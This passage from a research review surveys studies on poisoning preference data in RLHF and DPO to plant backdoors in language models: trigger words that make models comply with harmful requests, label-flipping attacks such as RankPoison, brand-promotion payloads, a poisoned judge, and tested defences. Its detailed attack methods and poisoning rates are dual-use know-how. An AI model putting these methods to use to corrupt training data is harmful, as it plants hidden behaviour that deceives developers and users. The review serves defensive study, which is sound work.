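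When the supervised data was clean, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs produced harmful answers to almost no triggered prompts. Corrupting only the supervised data worked at first. Changing 90 of its 4,500 refusal examples, or 2%, made the model comply with over 90% of triggered requests, but reinforcement learning with a clean reward model then brought that back to nearly zero. The backdoor lasted only when both stages were poisoned, and even then it failed completely on the smallest Qwen3 model.

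These results support Rando and Tramèr's original experiment, which poisoned both stages, but they count against the claim that poisoning the reward model alone is enough. The disagreement may come from the starting policies. A policy trained on thousands of refusal examples hardly ever complies with a harmful request, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy produces. The Llama-2 policies were trained on Anthropic's chosen responses, which are often evasive rather than firm refusals, so they probably complied more often to begin with. The experiments also used different triggers and measures of success, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Still, a developer whose model refuses reliably before reinforcement learning has some reason to expect that poisoned preferences alone will achieve little at these poisoning rates.

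An extra training stage can also help. When Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO between supervised fine-tuning and PPO, it suppressed the early backdoor, and a reward model with 5% poison did not restore it. When they introduced the poison during DPO instead, it survived into the final policy.

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks need less poison with DPO than with PPO. One would expect them to, because DPO has no separate reward model between the false labels and the policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that when pairs were poisoned at random, attacks on Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7B parameters needed 4% to 5% of the pairs, much the same as with PPO. A direct comparison of the two methods at 10% also gave similar results. In the 2026 experiments, however, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs in DPO produced 92.8% success on Qwen3 1.7B, the model that had resisted the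 attack through PPO.

A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the preference pairs rewarded negative remarks about AI when the prompt was about AI. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the poisoned response a higher probability than the rejected one in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%. Yet it made such remarks on only 7% of new prompts about AI. For the older Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 98.7% and 30%. The paper suggests that DPO rewards a relative change, so a model can satisfy it by making the rejected response less likely without becoming likely to write the chosen one. Some of the gap may also exist because the test measured preference on pairs from the training data and behaviour on new prompts.

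Training that replaces human judgments with automatically checked rewards is also vulnerable. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report planting a backdoor in such training with about 200 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the data.

### Robust training or a weak attack

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack, and some of their assumptions favored the attacker, which makes that conclusion stronger. The developer reused the attacker's prompts for reinforcement learning and used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning too, and nobody checked the labels. Even with these advantages, the attacker needed about 2,130 poisoned conversations. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) poisoned 25% of the data to get dependable backdoors for a public contest.

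The attack was weak in other ways. Collecting new human feedback was too expensive, so the simulated attacker had to use existing prompts and responses from Anthropic's models. A real worker would chat with the model under attack, see how it behaved and could write prompts that drew out a clear contrast between a harmful answer and a harmless one. Flipped pairs from the old data often lack that contrast. Sanderson and colleagues print two flipped pairs from the same dataset as illustrations, and neither contains a harmful answer. One has two mild replies to a question about vaccine hesitancy. The reward model learns very little about complying with dangerous requests from such a pair, although the pair counts in full towards the poisoning rate.

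Choosing the examples more carefully made a large difference in DPO but no consistent difference to the reward model, so it is hard to judge how much it would help. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on clean data, found the pairs whose labels it agreed with most strongly, and flipped those labels. On Llama-2, flipping 0.5% of pairs chosen this way did as much harm as flipping 4% at random: GPT-4 rated the answers 3.42 and 3.43 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Mistral and Gemma needed closer to 1% for a similar effect. DPO makes its largest corrections on the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly, which could explain the gain, but the loss for a reward model has the same property. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate learning steps reduce the advantage, but they did not test this.

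An ordinary crowdworker could not easily copy the method, since it requires a version of the target model trained on clean data. A different model may not work as a substitute, because the most useful pairs vary between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, but Llama-2 shared almost none with either.

Rando and Tramèr think a 5% poisoning rate is probably impractical for an attacker, but that depends on how the developer divides the work. Anthropic's busiest early crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of the data, so two of them together could have passed the threshold. But they would have had to put the trigger into well over half of their conversations, and a word that appears thousands of times in two people's prompts and nowhere else is easy to find by counting words.

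In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to fixed triggers, adding that a rare word seldom occurs in normal use and so affects almost nobody except the attacker. They replaced the rare word with several thousand expressions of anger, and report that models trained with DPO on a selection of these also responded to angry phrasings absent from the training data. Searching for a single string would not reveal such an attack, and people can trigger it without knowing that it exists.

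## Changing labels without changing any text

The attacker in the secret-word experiment could type a word into the prompt, but many annotators can only choose between finished responses. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested what an attacker could achieve by flipping those choices. Their attack aimed to make the model write longer responses, which cost users more because commercial services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Length also has little to do with safety, so they could check whether the attack damaged the model's safety training.

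### Longer answers, slightly less safe

RankPoison starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response, because flipping those labels rewards length. Many of these flips would also reward a harmful answer over a safe one, so RankPoison scores both responses with a reward model trained on clean data and keeps only pairs whose scores are close. It then flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

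The margin measures how badly a false label fits. A pair with margin m has a loss of −log σ(m) under its original label and −log σ(−m) after a flip, so the flip raises the loss by exactly m. When m is near zero, the false label is almost as probable as the true one under the clean model. The marzipan example assumed two equally good responses, and RankPoison searches a large dataset for such pairs. Length also varies by degree, unlike the presence of a word. While the reward model gives length little weight, a pair with twice the length difference has about twice the effect on that weight.

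Wang and colleagues used Meta's first-generation LLaMA-7B and the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. They flipped 5% of the labels (about 16,500 if they trained on the whole set), trained a reward model and then ran PPO. For comparison, they flipped 5% at random from the pairs in which the longer response had lost, so even the random attack favoured longer responses.

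| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the safer response higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

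The average answer grew by 22.5 tokens, or 36%, which is roughly one extra sentence. The reward model trained on clean labels leaned towards shorter responses, and the attack removed that preference without creating one for longer responses. Random flips shifted the model's length preference by 4.5 points and selected flips shifted it by 8.7, so selection nearly doubled the effect of each false label.

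Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the model keeps good safety performance holds in comparison with random flipping, but harmful answers still rose by a third. The average score from a clean reward model would not have revealed this increase, because the score rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.69. The margin filter provided most of the protection. Without it, answers averaged 116 tokens and 16.7% were harmful.

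The attack also worked on LLaMA-13B, where answers grew from 68 to 85 tokens while the share of harmful answers rose only from 4.7% to 5.4%. It barely worked on Meta's OPT-6.7B, where only 50.2% of answers were longer than the clean model's. But OPT-6.7B was a poor test, because it gave harmful answers 41% of the time even after clean training.

Flipping 1% of the labels failed with either method, and 3% was the lowest tested rate at which RankPoison lengthened answers. The effect shrank again above 5%. The margin filter leaves only a quarter of the data to choose from, so an attack that flips more labels has to include pairs with smaller length differences.

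A stronger effect on the reward model did not guarantee a stronger effect on the policy. Training the reward model for one pass, rather than two or three, gave it the strongest preference for length but lengthened the policy's answers the least. More passes of PPO made the answers longer.

The same method had a far larger effect on punctuation. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose, by their measure, from 1.7% to 76.3%. Based on the toy model, this may be because nearly every honest comparison is between responses of different lengths and so affects the value placed on length, while far fewer affect the value placed on exclamation marks.

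RankPoison needs the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and the ability to flip any label in it. It does not need the clean reward model, since a public safety classifier worked about as well in the margin filter. A real annotator sees only their own share of the pairs and would have far fewer to choose from, so the results for random flips may be a better guide to what ordinary annotators could do.

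### A common word as the trigger

An attacker who cannot edit prompts can still use a word that already appears in other people's prompts as a trigger. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions containing the word "How". Fewer than a quarter of the prompts were such questions, so flipping 5% of all labels meant flipping more than a fifth of the labels on those questions.

| | With "How": clean | With "How": poisoned | Without: clean | Without: poisoned |
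|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average answer, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 70.15% | – | 54.37% |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

The reward model learned the distinction well. Its preference for longer responses rose by 32 points on prompts with the trigger word "How" and by less than one point on the rest. The policy's answers grew by 15.6 tokens with the trigger and by 8.8 without it, a difference of only about 7 tokens, so the policy learned the distinction poorly.

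This is a weak backdoor because "How" only somewhat strengthens a general tendency to ramble, whereas the secret word could turn refusals into harmful answers. The leakage to other prompts may suit an attacker who wants to raise everyone's bills, but it makes the attack easier to notice, as does the rise in harmful answers on untriggered prompts from 8.5% to 14.3%. The results have no error margins, so a difference of a few tokens should be treated with some caution.

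### Promoting or demoting one response

Wu and colleagues tested a narrower goal in 2024. Their attacker picks one item and flips labels so that the reward model scores it above its rivals (promotion) or below them (demotion). They made the task hard by trying to promote the item that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

Researchers have compared two families of attack. The first, gradient-based attacks, estimates how a small change in each label would alter the target's score after training, and flips the labels with the most influence. A label affects the score only through training, so the exact calculation needs the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of parameters. Computing these is impossible for a large language model and slow even for modest networks. One approximation took about 12 hours per attack on Atari games.

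Similarity-based attacks skip the calculation and choose pairs by how similar one item is to the target. To promote a target, they flip the labels on pairs whose losing item is most similar to it, and to demote a target, they flip those whose winning item is most similar. A reward model that learns to overrate items similar to the target will usually overrate the target too. Similarity can be measured by raw features, the reward model's internal representation or the score.

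Wu and colleagues tried both families of attacks on simulated robots (Reacher, Hopper and Walker2D), three Atari games and Amazon product reviews. For language model safety, they could run only the similarity attacks. They measured success as the share of alternatives that the promoted item matched or beat.

| Domain | Success of the best promotion attack | Which family did better |
|---|---|---|
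| Safety of language model answers | 100% with 0.3% of labels flipped | Similarity (the only one feasible) |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 60–70% with 1%, 100% with 5% | Similarity, by a wide margin |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 100% with 10% | Gradient, slightly |
| Hopper | Over 60% with 5%, about 90% with 10% | Gradient, but similar up to 5% |
| Reacher and Walker2D | Just over 50% with 10% | Gradient, but similar up to 5% |
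| Atari games | Nearly 50% with 5% | Little difference |

The simple methods matched or beat the complex ones in most settings, especially when few labels were flipped. An annotator could carry out a rough version of a simple method by always favouring whatever looks most like the target. Attacks on the robots and Atari games weakened only slowly as the attacker saw less of the data.

The 0.3% result is the smallest share of flipped labels in either study, about 90 in a dataset of 30,000 pairs. It came from a single run on LLaMA-7B because each run was expensive, whereas the other experiments had five runs each. Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the dataset, which repeats a limited set of prompts and responses and contains many identical answers. An attacker who flips the comparisons involving copies of one answer can remove most of the honest evidence about that answer. A dataset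 with more varied answers might well need more flips.

The distortion reached the policy. Before the attack, the policy picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. With 1%, 3% and 5% of the labels flipped, it picked that response 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time. RankPoison had no effect with 1% of the labels flipped, but it was designed to change behaviour across all prompts, while Wu and colleagues needed the policy to favour only one response.

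### The defences failed for different reasons

Wang and colleagues tried one defence against RankPoison. They discarded the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, expecting false labels to fit poorly, and retrained. The average answer length fell from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, which removed about 40% of the added length, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

The margin filter probably explains much of this. A flipped pair with a margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69. The clean reward model misorders about 30% of honest test pairs, and each of those has a higher loss than that. A filter that removes the pairs with the highest losses will therefore discard many difficult but honest labels and keep many false ones.

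Wu and colleagues tested three more defences. One looks for pairs with unusual internal representations, and another, like the defence against RankPoison, removes pairs with high loss. The third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, so that no single label has much influence. ALIBI did best outside language models. On the Amazon data with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. On language model safety, none of the three made a significant difference, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped.

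Wu and colleagues think developers would get more protection by changing how they collect labels. They point out that only 70 annotators labelled the 330,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of the data. They recommend using more annotators, giving each a small share, and taking a majority vote on each pair.

### What flipping cannot reach

A word that appears in none of the candidate responses gains nothing directly from flipped labels. The opposing forces of an honest and a flipped label, 0.31 and 0.69 in the bread example, always add up to 1, so a flip changes the balance by the same amount whatever the model currently believes. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this for DPO with a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Each flip shifts the gradient of the loss by

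β × (features of one response − features of the other),

with the sign set by the original label. If no response contains "marzipan", the difference for that feature is zero in every pair, and no combination of flips can move its score.

The attacker's ability to raise a rare word's score is limited in a similar way. Suppose 20 pairs contain "marzipan" on one side only, and honest labellers prefer the answer with the word in half of them. The attacker can flip the other ten labels, which gives 20 wins and, with the earlier penalty of L = 1, a score of 2.13. Controlling a million other labels would not raise the score further. An attacker who could write new responses would not have this limit.

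This limit is less strict in real networks, where related words share features. Flipping labels to favour "almond" could also raise the score of "marzipan", though the attacker cannot control this side effect precisely.

When a feature is common, flipping labels takes fewer changes than adding new pairs, because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. Suppose a word appears on one side of 10,000 honestly labeled comparisons, and the response containing it wins half of them. To raise that share to 80%, an attacker must flip 3,000 losses or add 15,000 new wins.

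### The fewest flips that suffice

Yang and colleagues use the constant shift to find a minimum. For a chosen target policy, they calculate the gradient of the clean loss at that policy, which measures how hard the honest data pull back towards the clean result. The flips have to cancel that pull. No feature vector in their model is longer than 1, so a single flip can cancel at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

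(strength of the pull − tolerated error) / 2β flips.

In the 80% example, the pull is 3,000 and each flip cancels exactly 1, which gives the 3,000 flips found above. The pull is a sum over the honest pairs, so adding honest data relevant to the target usually raises the minimum number of flips.

The combined effect of label flips depends on their directions as well as their strengths. If 100 equally strong flips all move the model the same way, they have 100 times the effect of one. If their directions are all at right angles to each other, the combined effect is only ten times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of flips. Yang and colleagues use this to build a test that can rule out every attack with a given number of flips. The role of direction also helps to explain the 0.3% result, since flips on identical answers to the same prompt tend to move the model the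 same way.

Their experiments are small. On pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, they secretly chose 7 of 50 labels or 10 of 401, defined the target as the result of flipping them, and tested whether their algorithms could find those flips. The algorithms largely succeeded, but the design guarantees that a solution exists, so the experiments do not show that ten flips could produce a result someone actually wants. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses one of these algorithms to create test attacks, and allows intermediate targets because a fixed number of flips may not reach the full target.

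In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for one that changes fewer labels but has the same result. A reward model with 4,000 fixed features and 100,000 training pairs depends on the labels only through 4,000 weighted sums. Many different sets of labels give the same sums and therefore the same trained model, so a standard optimisation method can search for the set that requires the fewest changes. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and all the data, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously.

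To test the method under real conditions, Kusaka and colleagues applied it to RankPoison's 5% of flips and trained whole models with DPO.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Added length, all flips | Added length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
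| Anthropic comparisons, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic comparisons, Llama-2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic comparisons, Llama-2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

Within each of the first two datasets, the reduction in the poisoning rate grows with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. A third dataset, with 3,820 pairs, showed no reduction. Even in the best case, the poisoning rate falls only from 5% to about 3.5%, which is still about 5,600 false labels among 160,800.

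The attack with fewer flips was not always as effective, either. With Phi-3.5-mini on Anthropic's data, it used 30% fewer flips but added only half as much length. The Llama-2 results on that dataset are too noisy to show whether the attack became weaker, because the original attack's standard errors were 36 and 55 percentage points. The main results also don't include ordinary RankPoison at the same reduced flip rate, so some of the apparent reduction may only mean that the original attack didn't need a 5% flip rate.

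## Rewarding a fixed word or a chosen name in the response

An attacker who can write or edit responses as well as flip labels can put any word into a response and then mark that response as the winner, as in the marzipan example.

### A fixed word in front of the answer

In an appendix to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this. They altered 1% of the training pairs by placing a fixed string, either "GOOD!" or "That is a good question!", in front of one response and labelling that response as preferred. The string is a payload because it sits in the response, though they call it a trigger.

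They trained reward models from GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) and LLaMA-7B on four datasets: Stack Exchange answers, translations, summaries and paraphrased tweets. They added the payload to the start of responses that people had rejected and counted how often the reward model now ranked those responses first.

| Reward model | Payload | Average success rate | Range over four datasets | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, poisoned training |
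|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Word | 86.2% | 82.0–88.6% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-2 | Sentence | 89.7% | 87.4–90.3% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | Word | 85.5% | 83.3–87.6% | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | Sentence | 88.4% | 86.9–91.0% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

The larger model was no safer than one about a seventieth of its size. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, although the last figure in the table is a little too favorable because it includes an unexplained five-point rise on the tweets. Accuracy on the other three datasets fell by about two points each.

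Shen and colleagues do not report a baseline, which is needed to interpret the success rates. The clean LLaMA-7B model already misranked about a quarter of ordinary pairs, so roughly a quarter of the rejected responses would have outscored the preferred ones without any payload. An unpoisoned reward model might also give somewhat higher scores to responses containing an approving exclamation. The poison still explains most of the rise to 85% or more.

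They did not train a policy on the poisoned reward models, so the experiment leaves open whether a chatbot trained with them would open its answers this way. *BadGPT* (2023) had already described carrying a backdoor from a reward model into a language model through reinforcement learning. The attacker in that paper supplied the reward model and controlled the whole training process, which no annotator does.

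### Building pairs around a name

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) traced the effect of poisoned preference data through to the trained policy. The attacker adds new preference pairs to a public dataset to make the model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, for example to praise Coca-Cola. The researchers tested six names (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), each in a positive and a negative tone.

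They poisoned the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons (43,835 pairs) and Stanford Human Preferences (348,718 pairs of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes). To make the poisoned pairs, they had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite preferred replies to mention the name in either the right or the wrong tone. They then combined these rewrites with the original rejected replies in three ways.

| Chosen | Rejected | What the reward model can learn | Pairs added, Anthropic | Pairs added, Stanford |
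|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the wanted tone | Original losing reply | Mentions in the wanted tone are good | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Name in the wanted tone | Name in the opposite tone | The wanted tone is better than the opposite one | 500 | 750 |
| Original losing reply | Name in the opposite tone | Mentions in the opposite tone are bad | 500 | 750 |

The totals are 2,000 pairs (4.6% of the Anthropic data) and 3,500 pairs (1.0% of the Stanford data). The rewrites in the wanted tone also went into supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 2.3% and 5.1% of the examples.

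If a reply that praises the chosen name is preferred to an ordinary reply without it, the reward model can fit the pair by learning to reward the name alone. When both replies contain the name, its effect on the score cancels, so only the tone can explain the preference. Pairs in which a reply without the name is preferred to one that mentions it critically then lower the score of critical mentions.

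Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the effect of the opposite-tone pairs by training reward models without them. On the Anthropic data, replies that mentioned the name in the wanted tone then beat the reply people had originally preferred 99.6% of the time, and replies that mentioned it in the opposite tone did so 99.4% of the time. An attacker trying to promote praise of Coca-Cola would therefore have promoted insults too. With all three kinds of pair, the original reply beat the opposite-tone mention 78.7% of the time, but the win rate of wanted-tone mentions fell to 87.8%.

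Training the reward model to score opposite-tone mentions below the original reply took more poisoned data than training it to promote the name. With half as much poisoned data in the Anthropic dataset, replies with the wanted mention still scored higher 86.2% of the time, but the original reply outscored the opposite-tone mention only 20.6% of the time.

### How much of the preference belonged to the name

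The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google. In the main test, it compared the original preferred reply with a rewrite that mentioned the name in the desired tone. This comparison never appeared in its training data.

| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model scores the mention higher | Poisoned reward model scores the mention higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
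| Anthropic, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Stanford, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Stanford, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

On the Stanford data, the clean model already ranked the rewrites above the original Reddit replies about 65% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than many Reddit users. The poison added about 25 points there, compared with 66 points on the Anthropic data.

On the Anthropic data, length is another possible explanation. The replies in that dataset are short, and adding a name usually makes them longer. A rule that always picks the longer reply would have chosen the rewrite 77% of the time, so the reward model may have partly learned to give longer replies higher scores.

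To test how far the preference depended on the name, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, without retraining. The win rate fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on the Anthropic data and from 89.8% to 75.4% on the Stanford data. The drop shows, as they conclude, that the reward model was sensitive to the name, but the substitutes still received much of the benefit. On the Anthropic data, the clean model had ranked the original rewrites first only 22% of the time. If it would have ranked the swapped rewrites first equally often, nearly two-thirds of the gain carried over to the substitute names. After an attack meant to promote Coca-Cola, replies praising Coca-Cola won 97.0% of the time and replies praising Pepsi won 86.4%. In the toy model, "almond" gained from "marzipan" in the same way.

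### From the reward model to the answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy, FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), with best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy generates 32 replies, the reward model scores them, and the policy is then trained to imitate the highest-scoring reply. They did this for three rounds. The method as they describe it has no Kullback–Leibler penalty.

The next table averages their results over the six names. It gives the share of test prompts on which the top-ranked reply mentioned the name in the wanted tone. The "Before" results were measured after supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data but before any best-of-N training.

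| Dataset and tone | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 | Names for which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 10% | 57% | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Anthropic, negative | 1% | 5% | 33% | 4 of 6 |
| Stanford, positive | 19% | 64% | 71% | 5 of 6 |
| Stanford, negative | 6% | 11% | 13% | 3 of 6 |

They counted an attack as successful if mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds, and 18 of the 24 attacks met that standard. The percentages describe top-ranked replies, so a user who received a single unranked reply could have seen the name less often, at least until most of the model's replies contained it.

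The results behind these averages varied widely by name. On the Anthropic data, praise for each of the six names appeared in responses to at least 99.5% of prompts, including unrelated ones. Negative mentions of Planned Parenthood reached 75%, while those of Pfizer stayed below 1%. Negative mentions may have been harder to teach because an insult in the middle of a helpful answer makes the answer worse. The clean reward model's scores support this explanation on the Anthropic data but not on the Stanford data, where it scored negative rewrites slightly higher than positive ones.

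A strongly poisoned reward model did not always change the policy much. On the Stanford data, the reward model ranked praise for Coca-Cola above the original reply 94% of the time, but the share of replies containing such praise rose only from 3% to 6%. The policy rarely mentioned Coca-Cola to begin with, so the reward model had few chances to reinforce the praise. The low starting rate does not fully explain the result, however, because praise for refugees on the Anthropic data also started at 3% and rose to almost 100%.

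Baumgärtner and colleagues draw two thresholds from these runs. Every attack succeeded if the wanted mentions started above 5.3%, and all but one of the successful attacks had a reward model that ranked the mention first at least 82.8% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a policy that already mentions the name more than 5.3% of the time. However, six of the 18 successful attacks started below that level. Both thresholds also come from the same runs they describe, and the researchers trained no policy with a poisoned reward model and clean supervised data.

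They approximated the reverse case by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's replies. The reward model seldom chose replies with the name after supervised fine-tuning or the first round, even though the policy had written some. It began to choose them only when most of the replies contained the name. Based on this result, they suggest that developers take the data for the reward model and the policy from separate sources.

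### A nonsense token or a fluent mention

Nobody in these studies trained the same reward model and policy on both a meaningless token and a fluent name, so comparing the two means combining separate results. A meaningless token should be easy to learn, because it always looks the same and honest data hardly ever contain it. In Shen and colleagues' test, replies containing a fixed string won about 85% to 90% of comparisons after 1% poisoning. In the version of the Stanford experiment without tone control, 2,000 poisoned pairs, or about 0.6%, were enough for replies containing a name to win 98% of the time. These figures do not show which payload is easier to learn, because the fixed string was tested in replies that people had rejected, which is harder than the name's test in rewrites of the better reply.

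*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three triggers in a single experiment, though it does not test names. The triggers were a meaningless two-letter token, a distinctive writing style and an unusual sentence structure. The researchers poisoned a judge, a language model (here Mistral-7B) that reads an answer and writes out a grade from 1 to 5. At a 10% poisoning rate, they measured how many answers to 80 test prompts received the top grade.

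| What the attacker controls | Rare token | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Text and grades | 0% → 25% | 14% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Text, grades and choice of examples | 0% → 94% | 5% → 63% | 5% → 88% |

Tong and colleagues call rare words the strongest payload, which is true when the attacker has full control. When the attacker could set the text and grades but not choose the examples, a writing style worked far better than rare words. This may be partly because the attack damaged the judge in general, since its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%.

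The amount of poison does not easily explain the gap between 25% and 94% for the rare token. The attacker with full control changes only grades that were not already 5, but since the five grades were equally common, choosing at random would still change four-fifths as many. Losing a fifth of the changes should not matter so much, because a fully controlled attack with only 1% poisoning reached 81%.

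Unpoisoned reward models also favor some words over others. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. For every question, common words tended to score higher than rare ones in at least seven of the ten models. After the researchers adjusted for emotional tone, the link held in two to eight models, depending on the question. When they searched longer answers with one of the models, meaningless strings of programming tokens scored poorly whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing.

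A nonsense token may therefore start with a lower score than a familiar name. In the toy model, however, the word's bonus grew to offset most of a lower starting score, so this disadvantage is probably small.

Sampling is a much bigger obstacle, as it was for "marzipan". If a nonsense token also appeared once in a million replies, it would occur once or twice in a full round of best-of-N on the Anthropic prompts, which produces about 1.4 million replies. A company name is more likely to be sampled because it occurs in ordinary text, and a stock phrase such as "That is a good question!" is probably more likely still. Tong and colleagues avoided this obstacle by assuming that the attacker owns the model under evaluation and can train it to write the payload every time.

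### Were the poisoned pairs hard to find?

Baumgärtner and colleagues say that their poisoned pairs are hard to detect for two reasons. First, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% to 73% on both datasets, so a routine evaluation would not reveal the poisoning. Second, the poisoned replies were very similar to the preferred ones in wording and, according to a text-embedding model, in meaning. The researchers infer that clustering or outlier detection would not find the poisoned pairs, but they did not run a detector.

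Another of their measurements, however, shows that poisoned replies stand out as a group, even though a single one may look ordinary. They compared how often each token occurs in different groups of replies, using a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Preferred and rejected replies differed by 0.15 on the Anthropic data and 0.11 on the Stanford data. Preferred and poisoned replies differed by 0.27 and 0.32, about two and three times as much.

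A search for near-duplicates might find poisoned replies that a search for outliers misses, because each one is a close copy of a reply to the same prompt elsewhere in the dataset, with a name added. Counting names might also work, since 2,000 of the about 45,800 pairs in the poisoned Anthropic data mention the same company or group, mostly under unrelated questions. A person reading the pairs would notice some of them immediately. For example, one printed reply answers a question about facial wrinkles and ends with a line praising Coca-Cola.

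A fluent mention is still harder to spot than a nonsense token, which can be found by searching for strings that don't appear in normal text. Attackers can also make the mentions more natural. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning supervised instruction data, uses a second language model to rate how smoothly a name fits into each reply and feeds the rating back to the model writing the replies. *Best-of-Venom* had selected its rewrites only by length and whether they contained the name.

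The finished model's behaviour is also weak evidence of poisoning, because clean preference training can make a model favour a name. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that open models' brand recommendations shifted during DPO, although the training data contained almost no brand comparisons. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time before any fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. A developer who finds that a model favours one product would need to look for the cause in the data.

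### Who can write the winning answer

Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit stored responses and set their labels. They doubt that many people could do this, because most institutions select and guard their data carefully. Their doubt is reasonable for data collected in-house but less so for public preference datasets, which is why *Best-of-Venom* assumes an attacker who adds pairs to a public dataset. The attacker needs to publish a dataset or contribute to one, and a developer has to use it without removing the added pairs.

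Ordinary annotators, including Anthropic's crowdworkers, do not write the replies, so they cannot insert a name. Tong and colleagues base their example of a malicious annotator on Anthropic's arrangement, but most of their experiments put the payload in the response. A rare token in the instruction also worked, with 60% of answers getting the top grade, but the attacker in that experiment had full control. Their judge graded one answer at a time, so the prompt's effect did not cancel out.

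Reddit users come closer to the access that *Best-of-Venom* assumes. Anyone who posts a reply may be writing a future training example, and other users' votes supply the label. The writer does not control those votes, so a promoter without fake accounts would have to write replies that mention the product and are still good enough to get more votes than competing replies.

The top row of the judge experiment shows the results of almost exactly this attack, in which the attacker adds a token only to answers that already deserve the top grade. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the rare token raised the average grade only from 1.3 to 2.3, and one answer in 80 received a 5. In the toy model, a word also gained less when the winning answers that contained it were already better.

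## Votes from ordinary chatbot users

A chatbot user can write a prompt, read the reply and vote it up or down, but cannot edit a stored answer or change the label on somebody else's comparison. In *LLM Hypnosis*, which first appeared in July 2025, Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether these prompts and votes are enough to teach a model something false. They presented a revised version at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

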